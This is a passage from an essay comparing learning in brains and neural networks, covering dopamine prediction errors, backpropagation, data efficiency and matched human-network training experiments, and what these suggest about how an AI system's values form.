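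One result supports ANCCR and is hard for standard models to explain. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a tone led to sugar, with different waits between trials. The mice needed about 94 trials to learn when trials were a minute apart, but only about 9 when they were ten minutes apart. Learning took about the same total time in both cases, so the extra trials made no difference. This pattern held for gaps of 30 seconds to ten minutes but weakened at an hour, when mice took 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3. A temporal-difference model came close to the results only after the team scaled its learning rate by hand.

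Evidence from the circuit itself also supports the prediction-error theory. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports on experiments that Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard described in an October 2025 preprint. When the group used light to stimulate a type of neuron in the striatum, dopamine neurons fired in a burst, followed by a slightly delayed inhibition. Because of the delay, the dopamine neurons subtract what just happened from what is happening now, which approximates $V(s') - V(s)$. The circuit did this even in untrained mice. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, said the finding doesn't fully rule out his model, which also compares the current state with the previous one.

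On balance, some dopamine signals closely resemble temporal-difference errors, but the textbook version of the theory is incomplete. The dispute matters less for values than for neuroscience. In both models, whatever reliably comes before a reward gains importance, which is all that shard theory's story about the baby and the juice requires. Neither model explains $r$, and Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton, told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. This gap matters more than the dispute for predicting values, since Byrnes expects the innate reward system to account for much of human decency.

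The spacing result shows a difference between brains and artificial networks, because gradient descent has no equivalent of waiting ten minutes. What a network learns from an example depends on its weights, the other examples and the step size, but not on how much time has passed. So a developer can't count how often a rare but formative event happened in a person's life and infer from that how much training data it corresponds to.

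Language models also use reward differently from a mouse waiting for sugar. In a common reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, a model attempts the same problem several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass a test, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. This is a kind of prediction error, because a success on an easy problem changes the model less than a success on a hard one. But the method gives every step in an attempt the same credit, while the monkey's brain can credit the light that came a second before the juice.

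### How a learner finds the connections to change

A prediction error shows that something went better or worse than expected. The credit assignment problem is that the error doesn't identify which of billions of connections should change.

Artificial networks work out how to change each connection with backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the slopes used in gradient descent. The network produces an answer, and the program measures the error at each output, then works backwards. Each unit in the layer before the output receives a share of the error that depends on how strongly it influenced each output. Units in the layer before that receive shares from the units they influenced, and so on to the first layer. The program can then calculate whether each connection should grow stronger or weaker.

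Brains probably can't run backpropagation literally. The backward pass must use the same connection strengths as the forward pass, but a synapse carries signals in one direction, and a neuron has no known way to detect the strength of a synapse further along. Backpropagation also keeps the network's activity fixed while the errors travel back, whereas in the cortex, signals from later areas change how earlier areas fire. Neurons would also have to transmit the errors, which are precise positive and negative numbers, separately from their ordinary signals.

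Sending every neuron the same signal would be much easier, and dopamine does something like this. A neuron could strengthen whichever connections were active just before a reward. But when millions of neurons vary at once, any one neuron's effect on the outcome is very hard to separate from the effects of the others, so learning becomes extremely slow.

In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argue that the brain may approximate backpropagation. Feedback from later areas could push a neuron's activity towards a better value, and the neuron could then learn from the difference between its activity before and after the push, without a separate channel for errors. The backward connections may not need to copy the strengths of the forward ones exactly, either. Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network can learn when errors travel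 back through fixed random connections, because the forward connections gradually align with them. This method worked well on small problems, but a 2018 study by Lillicrap, Hinton and others found that it did much worse than backpropagation on large sets of photographs. Later versions that also adjust the backward connections closed most of the gap.

There is some evidence that neurons in the cortex receive individual error signals. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues let mice rotate an image on a screen using the activity of about ten neurons. Activity in one group turned the image towards the target, and activity in the other group turned it away. The team found signals related to reward and error in the branches where the neurons receive feedback. The direction of these signals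 depended on which group a neuron belonged to, which a single global signal couldn't explain. However, the result fits backpropagation and several of its rivals equally well.

In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024), Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues describe prospective configuration, a rival to backpropagation that predicts learning will proceed differently. Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the network's activity changes as a result. In prospective configuration, the activity first settles into the pattern that would fit the correct answer, and the weights then change to make that pattern more likely next time.

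Song and colleagues give the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. After an ear injury, it smells the salmon but doesn't hear the water. Backpropagation weakens the connections that led to the sound, including the shared one from the sight of the river, so the bear also expects less salmon next time. In prospective configuration, the activity settles into a compromise that must still account for the smell, so the connection to smell grows stronger to make up for the weakened shared connection.

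In a minimal network, the river activates one hidden unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and all three connections are set to 1. When the sound is missing, a small learning step that lowers the expected sound by 0.14 also lowers the expected smell, by 0.07 under backpropagation but only 0.02 under prospective configuration.

In simulations, prospective configuration learned better than backpropagation when examples arrived one at a time, when data were scarce and when the task kept changing. It also reproduced some patterns from human and animal experiments that backpropagation did not. These are good reasons to take it seriously as a theory of the brain, but the experiments measured behaviour, which other learning rules might also explain.

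This difference could matter for values. If a company penalises one bad behaviour in a network trained by backpropagation, the change may spread through shared units to other behaviour that nobody meant to alter. A brain that learns by prospective configuration might confine the change better. A person's values might then be more separate from one another than those of a network with the same experiences, and so harder to damage all at once. For now this is a conjecture based on small networks, and a very large network may have enough separate units to limit the damage.

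### How much experience each learner needs

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so Qwen3 was trained on roughly 270,000 times as many words as a child hears by that age.

That ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because such a model also learns law, medicine, programming and more than a hundred languages. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests what a language model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants may train on up to 100 million words, or 10 million in the stricter version. In 2024 the best text-only entry, GPT-BERT, trained on 100 million words and chose the grammatical sentence from a pair about 86% of the time, close to the 89%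 that individual people score. It scored about 58% on a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, where guessing gives 50%.

So grammar doesn't require trillions of words, but most of what a child knows about the world seems hard to get from this much text alone. The organisers also found that entries using more computing power did better, partly because they went over the same text many times. Since 2025 the organisers have limited entrants to ten passes over the text.

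Children have other sources of information. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, similar to the amount of text in the largest training sets. Vision can't be the whole explanation, since blind children also learn to talk without trillions of words, but it does help with learning what words mean. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the right picture about 62% of the time.

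Innate structure can also reduce how much a child needs to learn from scratch. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman. The model starts with a detector for one object causing another to move, and uses it to learn what hands look like. With an innate face detector, it can then learn to tell where people are looking, since people tend to look at what their hands are doing. These two simple detectors let the model learn a skill that would be hard to encode directly in a genome.

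A body lets a learner choose its own data. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs. One kitten walked around a small arena while the other rode in a basket that copied the first kitten's movements. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked developed normal responses to depth. A language model in pretraining is more like the kitten in the basket. During reinforcement learning it produces its own attempts and learns from the results, which is more like a child's active learning.

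Brains keep learning without losing most of what they knew, but networks trained on one task after another often forget the earlier ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. Learning the second set destroyed what it had learned from the first. Sleep may help the brain avoid this. In 1994 recordings from rats, neurons that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. DeepMind used the same idea in its 2013 Atari program, which stored its experiences and trained on random samples of them. A language model's repeated passes through its training data may therefore be more like a childhood than they seem, since the brain also goes over its experience more than once.

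The difference in how much data children and models need is weak evidence for either side of the debate about values, because a learner that needs 1,000 times as many examples could still end up wanting the same things. It matters more that a child's few examples come with pain, affection and consequences, while most of a model's examples are text about things that happened to someone else.

### When brains and networks look alike inside

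Nobody can yet observe the brain's learning rule directly, so some researchers compare what brains and networks have learned. They record a person's or animal's brain responses to a set of pictures or sentences and give the same material to a network. They then test how well the network's internal activity predicts the brain's, or whether items that produce similar activity in the brain also do so in the network.

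In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects predicted about half of the variation in the activity of neurons high in a monkey's visual system, though the networks hadn't been trained on brain data. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings of people reading and listening. On one set of brain scans, the best model predicted nearly all the variation that wasn't noise, and models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity. This is the best evidence that learning to predict text can lead a network to organise language in something like the way the brain does.

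Both kinds of comparison can give a high score for the wrong reason. If a test uses pictures of two yellow bananas and two red apples, a system that sorts by shape will perfectly match one that sorts by colour, because both treat the bananas as alike, the apples as alike and the two groups as different. Adding a red banana would reveal the difference, because only the system that sorts by shape would group it with the other bananas. The maze program had the same problem, since seeking exits and seeking the top right corner worked equally well in training.

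Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues make this objection at length in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023). They argue that predicting responses to a large collection of natural images doesn't test why a network succeeds, because many features vary together in them. They want experiments that vary one feature at a time, as psychologists do, and they list many such experiments on which networks and people differ. In a well-known example from 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the outline of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for a standard network. But in 2023, a much larger vision model from Google chose the shape 87% of the time.

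The language results have a similar weakness. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined three of the datasets Schrimpf's team had used. Brain recordings from neighbouring moments resemble each other, so a model can score well if the test items come from the same passages as the training items. In such tests, a trivial feature that encoded only closeness in time outperformed the language models. When the team tested the models on passages left out of training, their advantage shrank greatly.

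Mammals have grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced points as the animal moves around. Earlier studies had found similar units in networks trained to keep track of their position, which suggested that the task itself explains why brains have them. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained more than 11,000 such networks. Most learned to track position, but grid-like units appeared only when the correct answer was encoded in particular ways that had little biological basis. The networks resembled the brain partly because researchers had chosen settings that produced grid-like units.

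These objections show that a good match between brains and networks is weak evidence about the learning rule, though not that the two work differently. A match is even weaker evidence about values, because a sociopath may represent a crying child in much the same way as other people do but respond very differently. Most studies of this kind measure what a learner recognises, not what it aims for.

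### Which differences would change the values

Steel's method for choosing between rats and mice suggests looking for differences that would change the outcome. Backpropagation needs exact copies of connection strengths, which the brain doesn't have. But if both methods lead to the same behaviour in new situations, this is like a difference between two animals that doesn't change how a poison affects them. Better candidates are how far a reward's effect spreads through shared units, whether old associations survive after the rewards stop, and whether the learner keeps changing when it meets new options. The source of the reward matters most, but it is a separate part of the schema, so better learning rules can't make up for a reward that tracks the wrong thing.

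Tice and colleagues kept the learning rule fixed and changed the text about AI that their models trained on. In scenarios that the added documents did not cover, the models trained on bad and on good examples ended up 34 percentage points apart. To measure how much the learning rule matters, researchers could train the same pair of models again with prospective configuration or another brain-like rule. If the gap stayed about the same, that would suggest the effect of the training environment doesn't depend much on the rule, and evidence from human upbringing would apply more easily to AI. If the gap shrank to 5 points or reversed, our ignorance of the brain's learning rule would be a serious objection to the human comparison.

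The same models should also be tested on choices between two goals that earned equal reward in training, since any rule that learns the task will do well on goals that training rewarded differently. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because prospective configuration needs many rounds of settling for each example on ordinary chips. Researchers have mostly tried it on small networks with tasks such as classifying images, where there are no values to compare.

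## Experiments that train people and networks the same way

Researchers can compare how brains and networks respond to training without knowing the brain's learning rule. In a matched experiment, people and networks learn the same task from the same examples in the same order. The researchers then change the examples or their order and see whether the change affects people and networks in the same way. Steel recommends this kind of late-stage comparison.

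It also helps to test learners throughout training, because a single test at the end might miss differences in how they learn. *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024) found that networks needed about as much data as people. But people could handle new examples almost from the start, while networks first learned details of the training examples and only later could handle new ones.

### When a new rule resembles an old one

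Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, tested how learning a new rule affects an old one. Participants saw pictures of six made-up plants and placed each one on a ring, first where it grows in summer and then where it grows in winter. The winter position was always the same angle away from the summer one, for example 120° clockwise, but nobody told the participants this. The screen showed the correct position after each answer, except for one plant in winter, which participants could place correctly only by applying the rule.

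After 120 answers, six new plants appeared, with no warning that the rule might have changed. The rule stayed the same for 103 people, shifted by 30° for 101 and shifted by 180° for the other 101. After 120 more answers, the original plants came back with feedback only on their summer positions, so the winter answers showed which rule each person was using.

Each participant was paired with a network that trained on the same sequence. The networks were very simple, with a single hidden layer of 50 units, and they went through each sequence 100 times because they learn slowly. In the table, accuracy runs from 0 (the opposite side of the ring) to 1 (exactly right). The effect size is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations.

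| Comparison | Difference in people | Effect size in people | Difference in networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy kept when the new plants appear, same rule against 180° | 0.24 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy kept when the new plants appear, 30° against 180° | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Chance of using the new rule on the old plants, 30° against 180° | 0.20 | 0.53 | about 1 |

People and networks both learned a new rule more easily when it was similar to the old one, but a similar rule also interfered more with the old one. Similarity affected the networks four or five times as strongly. After learning a rule 30° away, the networks lost the old rule completely, while many people kept it.

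Holton and colleagues could look inside the networks to see why. A network represented the first six plants as points on a plane within its hidden layer. If the new rule was the same or 30° away, it put the new plants on that plane. This made learning fast, but adjusting the plane's outputs for the new plants also changed the answers for the old ones. If the new rule was 180° away, the network slowly built a second plane at right angles to the first and kept its answers for the old plants.

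It may seem odd that the opposite rule does the least damage, but the geometry explains it. Let $s$ be a plant's summer position and $R_A$ the rotation that gives its winter position. Together the two correct answers are $(s, R_A s)$, a point in four dimensions, and all the answers that rule A allows lie on one plane. Rule B allows a different plane, and the angle between the planes is half the angle between the rules:

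$$\varphi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta$$

Rules 30° apart have planes only 15° apart, so a network can handle both by slightly adjusting what it has already learned. Rules 180° apart have planes at right angles, so the network can learn one without changing the other.

Nobody recorded the participants' brain activity, so shared planes are only a plausible explanation of what people did. Holton and colleagues do cite a study in which mice with more separate neural representations of two tasks had less interference.

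### Lumpers and splitters

Of the 80 people who learned the 30° rule properly, 38 (47.5%) then used it on the old plants, and the other 42 went back to the old rule. Holton and colleagues call the first group "lumpers", after Darwin's name for naturalists who merge similar species, and the others "splitters".

The team could imitate both groups by changing the size of a network's starting weights. A network with very small starting weights has to learn its internal features from the task, so they come to reflect the rule (the "rich" regime). A network with large starting weights responds differently to every plant even before training, and mostly learns to map those random responses to answers (the "lazy" regime).

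| | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when the new plants appear | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy on the plant without winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on summer positions | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Lumpers were better at everything that needed the rule. Splitters were better at remembering individual plants, and they correctly recalled which half of the study a plant had first appeared in 90% of the time, compared with 76% for lumpers. One setting reproduced the whole pattern in the table, which is impressive. But the brain has no known equivalent of that setting, and nobody has checked whether lumpers in this task are also lumpers in other tasks.

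If values behave like these rules, fine-tuning a model on a slightly different standard of honesty may damage the old standard more than teaching it something unrelated would. That assumption is very uncertain, and even for simple rules the effect of similarity depends on the training schedule. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (2025), Menghi, Johnston and colleagues had 54 people learn two tasks with their trials mixed together. People whose tasks shared a hidden structure got 60% right in training, compared with 67% for people whose tasks had different structures (an effect size of 0.80). The team had expected the opposite. The gap shrank with practice, and networks also took longer to separate the tasks when they were similar. In *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference* (2025), Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues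 again found that mixing similar tasks hurt people's performance, but they did not find the same pattern when people learned the tasks one after the other.

Whether people appear to learn like a neural network can also depend on details as small as one unit in the network. Menghi, Kacar and Penny (2021), in *Multitask learning over shared subspaces*, taught 80 people two tasks in succession and found that structure shared between the tasks broadly helped. A network showed the same benefit if it had one unit in its first hidden layer and a learning rule that protected important weights. The benefit disappeared with two units or without that protection.

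### A rule with exceptions

Holton's experiment varied what came second, while Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, kept the examples the same and varied only their order. They asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in wings, antennae and body pattern, making eight kinds. Sorting by one feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six kinds and the wrong answer for the other two.

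Everyone saw each kind of bug equally often over 240 trials in five blocks. In one group, the share of exceptions rose from zero in the first block to half in the last. In a second group it stayed at a quarter, and in a third it fell from half to zero. Each person again had a twin network, this time with 32 hidden units and the same number of trials as the person. A final test without feedback showed which strategy each learner had ended up with.

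| Order of examples | People who learned rule and exceptions | Networks that did | People who learned only the rule | Networks that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions phased in | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Evenly mixed | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Exceptions phased out | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

The training order affected people and networks in the same direction, but its effect on the share that learned the exceptions was only about half as large in networks. Rubruck and colleagues also measured how much the networks' mix of strategies differed from people's. The average gap was 0.091 when they compared people with networks trained in the same order, and 0.120 when they shuffled the networks between orders. This difference is highly statistically significant, but most of the resemblance has nothing to do with the order, since even the shuffled networks were fairly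 close to people.

In the evenly mixed group, both people and networks began by getting the exceptions wrong more often than chance, which is what happens when a learner applies the simple rule to everything. Why some never get past this stage is easiest to see in a chain of two weights, $y = abx$. The slope for each weight contains the other as a factor:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a} = bx, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial b} = ax$$

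Suppose a feature of the bugs isn't much use early on, and its two weights are both 0.01. They will then grow fifty times more slowly than weights of 0.5, even once the feature starts to matter. Rubruck and colleagues call this compression, since the network has squeezed out features that the rule doesn't need. Phasing in exceptions keeps producing errors that the rule can't fix, which forces the network to use the ignored features again.

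They measured compression with the participation ratio, which counts how many directions a network's hidden activity effectively uses:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and 3 if three directions share it equally. Networks trained with exceptions phased in ended with a ratio of 2.37, compared with 2.27 for networks trained on an even mix. The difference is small, but across all the networks, a higher ratio went with better accuracy on exceptions (a correlation of 0.70).

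People can also be slow to notice a feature they have learned to ignore. Rubruck and colleagues cite experiments in which people learned that colour was irrelevant, then went hundreds of trials without noticing that colour now gave the answer every time. Reaction times in the bug experiment fit the same account. In the third block, when all groups saw the same share of exceptions, people took 15% longer over exceptions than over other bugs if the exceptions were being phased in, but 8% longer with an even mix. The extra time suggests that they had begun to treat exceptions as a separate case.

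Order may matter partly because learners remember recent examples best. To check this, the team gave every network a final block with the ordinary mix of bugs. Phasing exceptions in still helped, but less than before, and phasing them out no longer did harm. People didn't get this block, so the 19.4% in the table may partly reflect how long ago they had last seen many exceptions.

The second experiment is better evidence because it tested a prediction that could have failed. If phasing in exceptions works by undoing compression, it should help more when a learner has more compression to undo. Another 1,027 people first sorted a different set of bugs. Half learned a rule about one feature, and the rest learned a rule that needed two, such as "good if round wings go with a heart pattern or double wings with stripes, otherwise bad". The twin networks had a participation ratio of 1.09 after training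 on the one-feature rule and 2.93 after the two-feature rule. Then everyone moved on to the rule with exceptions.

| Earlier training | Learned rule and exceptions, even mix | Learned them, exceptions phased in |
|---|---|---|
| One-feature rule | 41.7% | 78.8% |
| Two-feature rule | 51.4% | 73.4% |

The prediction held for both people and networks. In the networks, the gain in accuracy on exceptions was nearly three times as large after the one-feature rule. When the team froze the hidden layer to prevent compression, earlier training no longer affected the gain. The team kept the networks' main settings from the first experiment, so the match with people didn't come from choosing new ones.

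This is relevant to Scott Alexander's example of the child who settles on "never steal". A learner that settles early on a simple rule may stop noticing the features that distinguish the exceptions. But when the exceptions came gradually, most people did learn them, so a simple early rule isn't necessarily permanent. Also, a person who sorts an exceptional bug wrongly sees the right answer immediately, whereas a child who never steals may never find out what would have happened if they had.

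### Blocks that help people and harm networks

In other experiments, the same change in training schedule has opposite effects on people and networks. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (2018), Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues had people decide which trees to plant in two gardens. Leafiness determined which trees grew well in one garden, and branchiness in the other. Some people practised one garden for a long block and then the other, while others switched between gardens at random. On a later test that mixed the gardens, the people who had practised in blocks did better. Ordinary networks learn both gardens perfectly with mixed training, but after blocked training they treat the first garden as if it were the second.

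Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, reversed the networks' result with two additions. One makes the network's signal for the current garden sluggish, so that it carries over from earlier trials:

$$c_t = \alpha\, c_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the garden on trial $t$, $c_t$ is the signal the network receives, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the earlier signal carries over. In a long block, the carried-over signal almost always matches the current garden. When gardens alternate at random, the signal mixes the two, and the network drifts towards one compromise rule for both, as people in the mixed group did. The other addition is a Hebbian step, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. It links each garden to its own set of hidden units, so learning about the second garden doesn't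 change the units used for the first.

With both additions, networks did better after blocked training, and their mistakes resembled people's. So the original difference doesn't reflect a permanent limit of networks. But the team added these parts to reproduce the human results, and the Hebbian step needed careful tuning and worked less well as blocks got longer. People's advantage from blocked training was also fairly modest, at roughly half a standard deviation, while ordinary networks did far better with mixed training.

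In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, people read 200 short stories, each set in one of two cafés, and kept guessing what would happen next. The café determined the order of events, but nobody told them this. As with the trees, blocked training helped people, while models that didn't keep the two settings apart lost what they had learned.

These results seem to conflict with Holton's, in which many people overwrote an old rule. The cues in the two tasks may explain the difference. Here, a picture of the garden came before every tree, whereas in Holton's experiment only the unfamiliar plants marked the change of rule. People may protect what they know mainly when they can tell that they are in a different situation.

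### Learning in the weights and learning from the prompt

The networks above had only in-weight learning, the ordinary kind, in which training changes the weights. Modern language models are also capable of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt and applies it to a new case without changing its weights.

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) argue in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* that people have counterparts of both. They start from an earlier experiment in which people learned categories. People did better with examples grouped in blocks if a simple rule on one feature separated the categories (an effect size of 0.47). They did better with mixed examples if the categories depended on two features at once, so that no simple rule would work (0.33).

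Russin and colleagues first trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, from random weights. It could learn only by changing its weights, and it did better with mixed examples in both cases. They then trained another transformer on many rule-based tasks until it could learn new ones in context. This network showed both human patterns. Blocks helped when it could infer the rule from its prompt. Otherwise, its errors led to weight changes that made it forget the earlier block, as an ordinary network would.

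The network did better with blocked examples partly because its practice tasks had come in blocks, so this half of the match was to some extent built in. But the team found the same advantage in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, language models with no training for such tasks. The models had to work out how an animal's colour and species determined its position on a grid. In the original study, 47 of 58 people generalised correctly on this task after blocked examples, compared with 36 of 60 after mixed ones.

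In Russin's account, a learner that works out a pattern quickly makes few errors, and so stores little in its weights. When the team limited how much of its prompt the network could use, the network learned more slowly but remembered more once the prompt was removed. People also remember better what they learned under a heavier load on working memory. This suggests that if a prompt already gets a model to behave well during training, training may change the model very little, and the good behaviour may disappear when the prompt is removed.

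This also bears on the dispute over what in an AI system corresponds to a human lifetime. Pope said training, and Vaniver said reading a prompt. If Russin and colleagues are right, each answer fits part of a lifetime.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, come closest to testing which of two successful strategies a learner prefers. Their 530 participants saw seven pictures and seven numbers around a ring, with one of the pictures repeated in the middle, and had to give the number that went with the repeated picture. The right number was always three steps clockwise from the matching picture on the ring. Each picture also kept the same number throughout training, so participants could get every answer right either by using the three-step rule or by memorising the pairs.

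The researchers varied how often pictures repeated. The $k$-th most common picture appeared with probability proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, so all pictures were equally common at $\alpha = 0$ and a few dominated at $\alpha = 4$. The researchers then tested the rule on new pictures, and memory on old pictures that had no match on the ring.

| Training | People, rule test | People, memory test | Transformers, rule test | Transformers, memory test |
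|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures equally common | 86% | 7% | about 100% | about 10% |
| A few pictures dominate | 17% | 97% | about 10% | about 100% |

Random guessing would score 10%. In both people and transformers, the switch from one strategy to the other came at around $\alpha = 1$. Some tests used a familiar picture in a place on the ring where the rule gave a different number from the memorised one. Again, both people and transformers followed the rule after varied training and their memory after repetitive training. The maze example has the same ambiguity, and here people's choices after a given kind of training would have predicted the network's well.

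Training order affected people and transformers differently. People who saw varied examples first and repetitive ones later learned the rule better than people who saw them in the reverse order, and they memorised just as well. Transformers gained nothing from either order, because they lost the first strategy while learning the second. Although Rubruck's networks did benefit from a good order, evidence about which examples a person needs seems to carry over to networks more reliably than evidence about when the person needs them.

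### Critical periods

Some human learning has a critical period, a stage of life in which a person learns something easily and after which learning it becomes much harder. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) describes the main evidence from language. Deaf people who first meet a sign language late tend not to reach native fluency, and the later people start a second language, the harder they find it. Researchers still dispute when the period ends and how sharply.

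Adults who move abroad usually keep their native language and speak the new one with an accent. Language models seem to have the opposite problem. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) notes that models transfer what they know to a second language well, so starting late is no handicap, but that they tend to forget the first. Developers can prevent this by keeping some first-language text in the training data.

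However, networks can have something like a critical period in vision. In a 2019 paper, Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto trained image classifiers on blurred pictures and later switched to sharp ones, to imitate a child with cataracts. If the switch came too late, the networks never fully caught up. So a critical period doesn't require a brain that matures on a biological schedule, though the language results suggest that networks don't have one for everything.

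Even if some human values, perhaps including trust in other people, have a critical period, a developer can't assume that a model's values would have one too. Late training might still instil a value that a person could acquire only as a child, or remove one that a person would have kept. The good examples in Tice and colleagues' pretraining had a lasting effect, but their post-training wasn't designed to remove it.

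### From sorting bugs to values

These experiments make it harder to argue that networks simply respond to training differently from people. Both people and networks became more forgetful, more rule-bound or more reliant on memory when their examples were changed in the same ways. This supports the comparison with humans, but several things limit how far it extends to values.

The networks in these experiments are tiny. Rubruck's had 32 hidden units. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's transformer had two attention heads, the parts that let it relate one item to another, while a large language model has thousands of them. Bigger networks may have enough capacity to represent similar tasks separately, which would weaken the interference that Holton and colleagues found.

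Researchers also chose many of the networks' settings to fit human results. Rubruck and colleagues tried 35 combinations of learning rate and noise and kept the one whose accuracy was closest to the human average. They also assumed that the networks, like distracted participants, would sometimes answer at random. The similar learning curves are therefore weak evidence by themselves, but the benefit of phasing in exceptions is much stronger because it appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations.

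Even with such fitting, the effects differ in size between people and networks. Holton's networks reacted four or five times as strongly as people, and Rubruck's about half as strongly. Someone who knew only the human results would have predicted the direction of both effects correctly but their sizes badly. Human results can help a developer judge whether more varied training will push a model towards a general rule, but not how much variety is enough.

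The people and networks also started with different amounts of prior learning. Holton's and Rubruck's participants were adults between 18 and 40, while most of the networks began with random weights. Rubruck's second experiment partly corrected for this by giving both the same earlier training, half an hour of sorting bugs, but the people still had years of other learning that the networks lacked.

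The most serious limit of these experiments is that every task had a right answer, which the feedback usually revealed. This is much more like pretraining than like coming to love music through praise, where nobody supplies a correct answer and what counts as good depends on the learner's own reward circuits. By Bartha's test, the experiments support drawing conclusions about AI systems from how people infer rules from examples, but not from how experience shapes what people want, because the experiments didn't examine that.

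### A matched experiment on social preferences

A sharing game could bring such experiments closer to values. People and language models would repeatedly divide points between themselves and a partner. A simple measure of how much a learner cares about its partner is the weight $\lambda$ in

$$U = x_{\text{self}} + \lambda\, x_{\text{partner}}$$

where $x$ is the number of points each receives. For example, a learner that prefers 7 points each to 10 for itself and none for its partner has a $\lambda$ above 3/7, or about 0.43.

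In training, generosity would benefit every learner, because partners would return the favour later. A learner could then succeed either by caring about its partner or by being generous only to get something back. To distinguish these, the test would give each learner a new partner who can't return the favour, with no feedback and no sign that anyone is watching. One group might train with partners who are kind from the start, and another with partners who exploit them at first and become kind later. Each model would play the same sequence of games as one of the people. The researchers would compare how far each kind of training moved $\lambda$ in people and in models.

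The models should be pretrained, since a network with random weights has no concept of a partner. The team should also finalize all the models' settings before seeing any human results. It should retest people after a few weeks and models after some unrelated training, because a passing habit might otherwise look like a value.

Even if researchers give both learners the same points, they can't give them the same reward, because a person may also enjoy being thanked, whereas a model trained on points gets only the points. The experiment could use this difference by having some partners say thank you but give nothing back. On Byrnes's account, thanks should raise $\lambda$ in people through their innate social circuits, but should have little effect on it in a learner without such circuits. A language model might respond anyway, because its pretraining text contains many examples of people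 responding to thanks. Pretraining a second model with most of those passages removed, much as Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI, would show how much of the response came from the text.

An hour of play would probably change an adult's values only slightly. A study would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation. That is feasible, since Rubruck and colleagues recruited more than a thousand people to sort bugs. Larger shifts probably take years of childhood experience, which researchers could not ethically assign.

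## How far upbringing shapes human values

Ordinary families can't show how much upbringing matters, because parents provide both their children's genes and their home. Researchers try to separate the two by studying twins and adopted children. In a few experiments, children's surroundings changed for reasons unrelated to their genes.

### How twins separate genes from homes

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. The standard model splits the differences between people into three shares. Heritability ($h^2$) is the share due to genes, the shared environment ($c^2$) is whatever makes children from one home more alike, and $e^2$ is everything else. The correlations between twins are then

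$$r_{\text{identical}} = h^2 + c^2, \qquad r_{\text{fraternal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + c^2$$

and solving for the three shares gives

$$h^2 = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}}), \qquad c^2 = 2\,r_{\text{fraternal}} - r_{\text{identical}}, \qquad e^2 = 1 - r_{\text{identical}}$$

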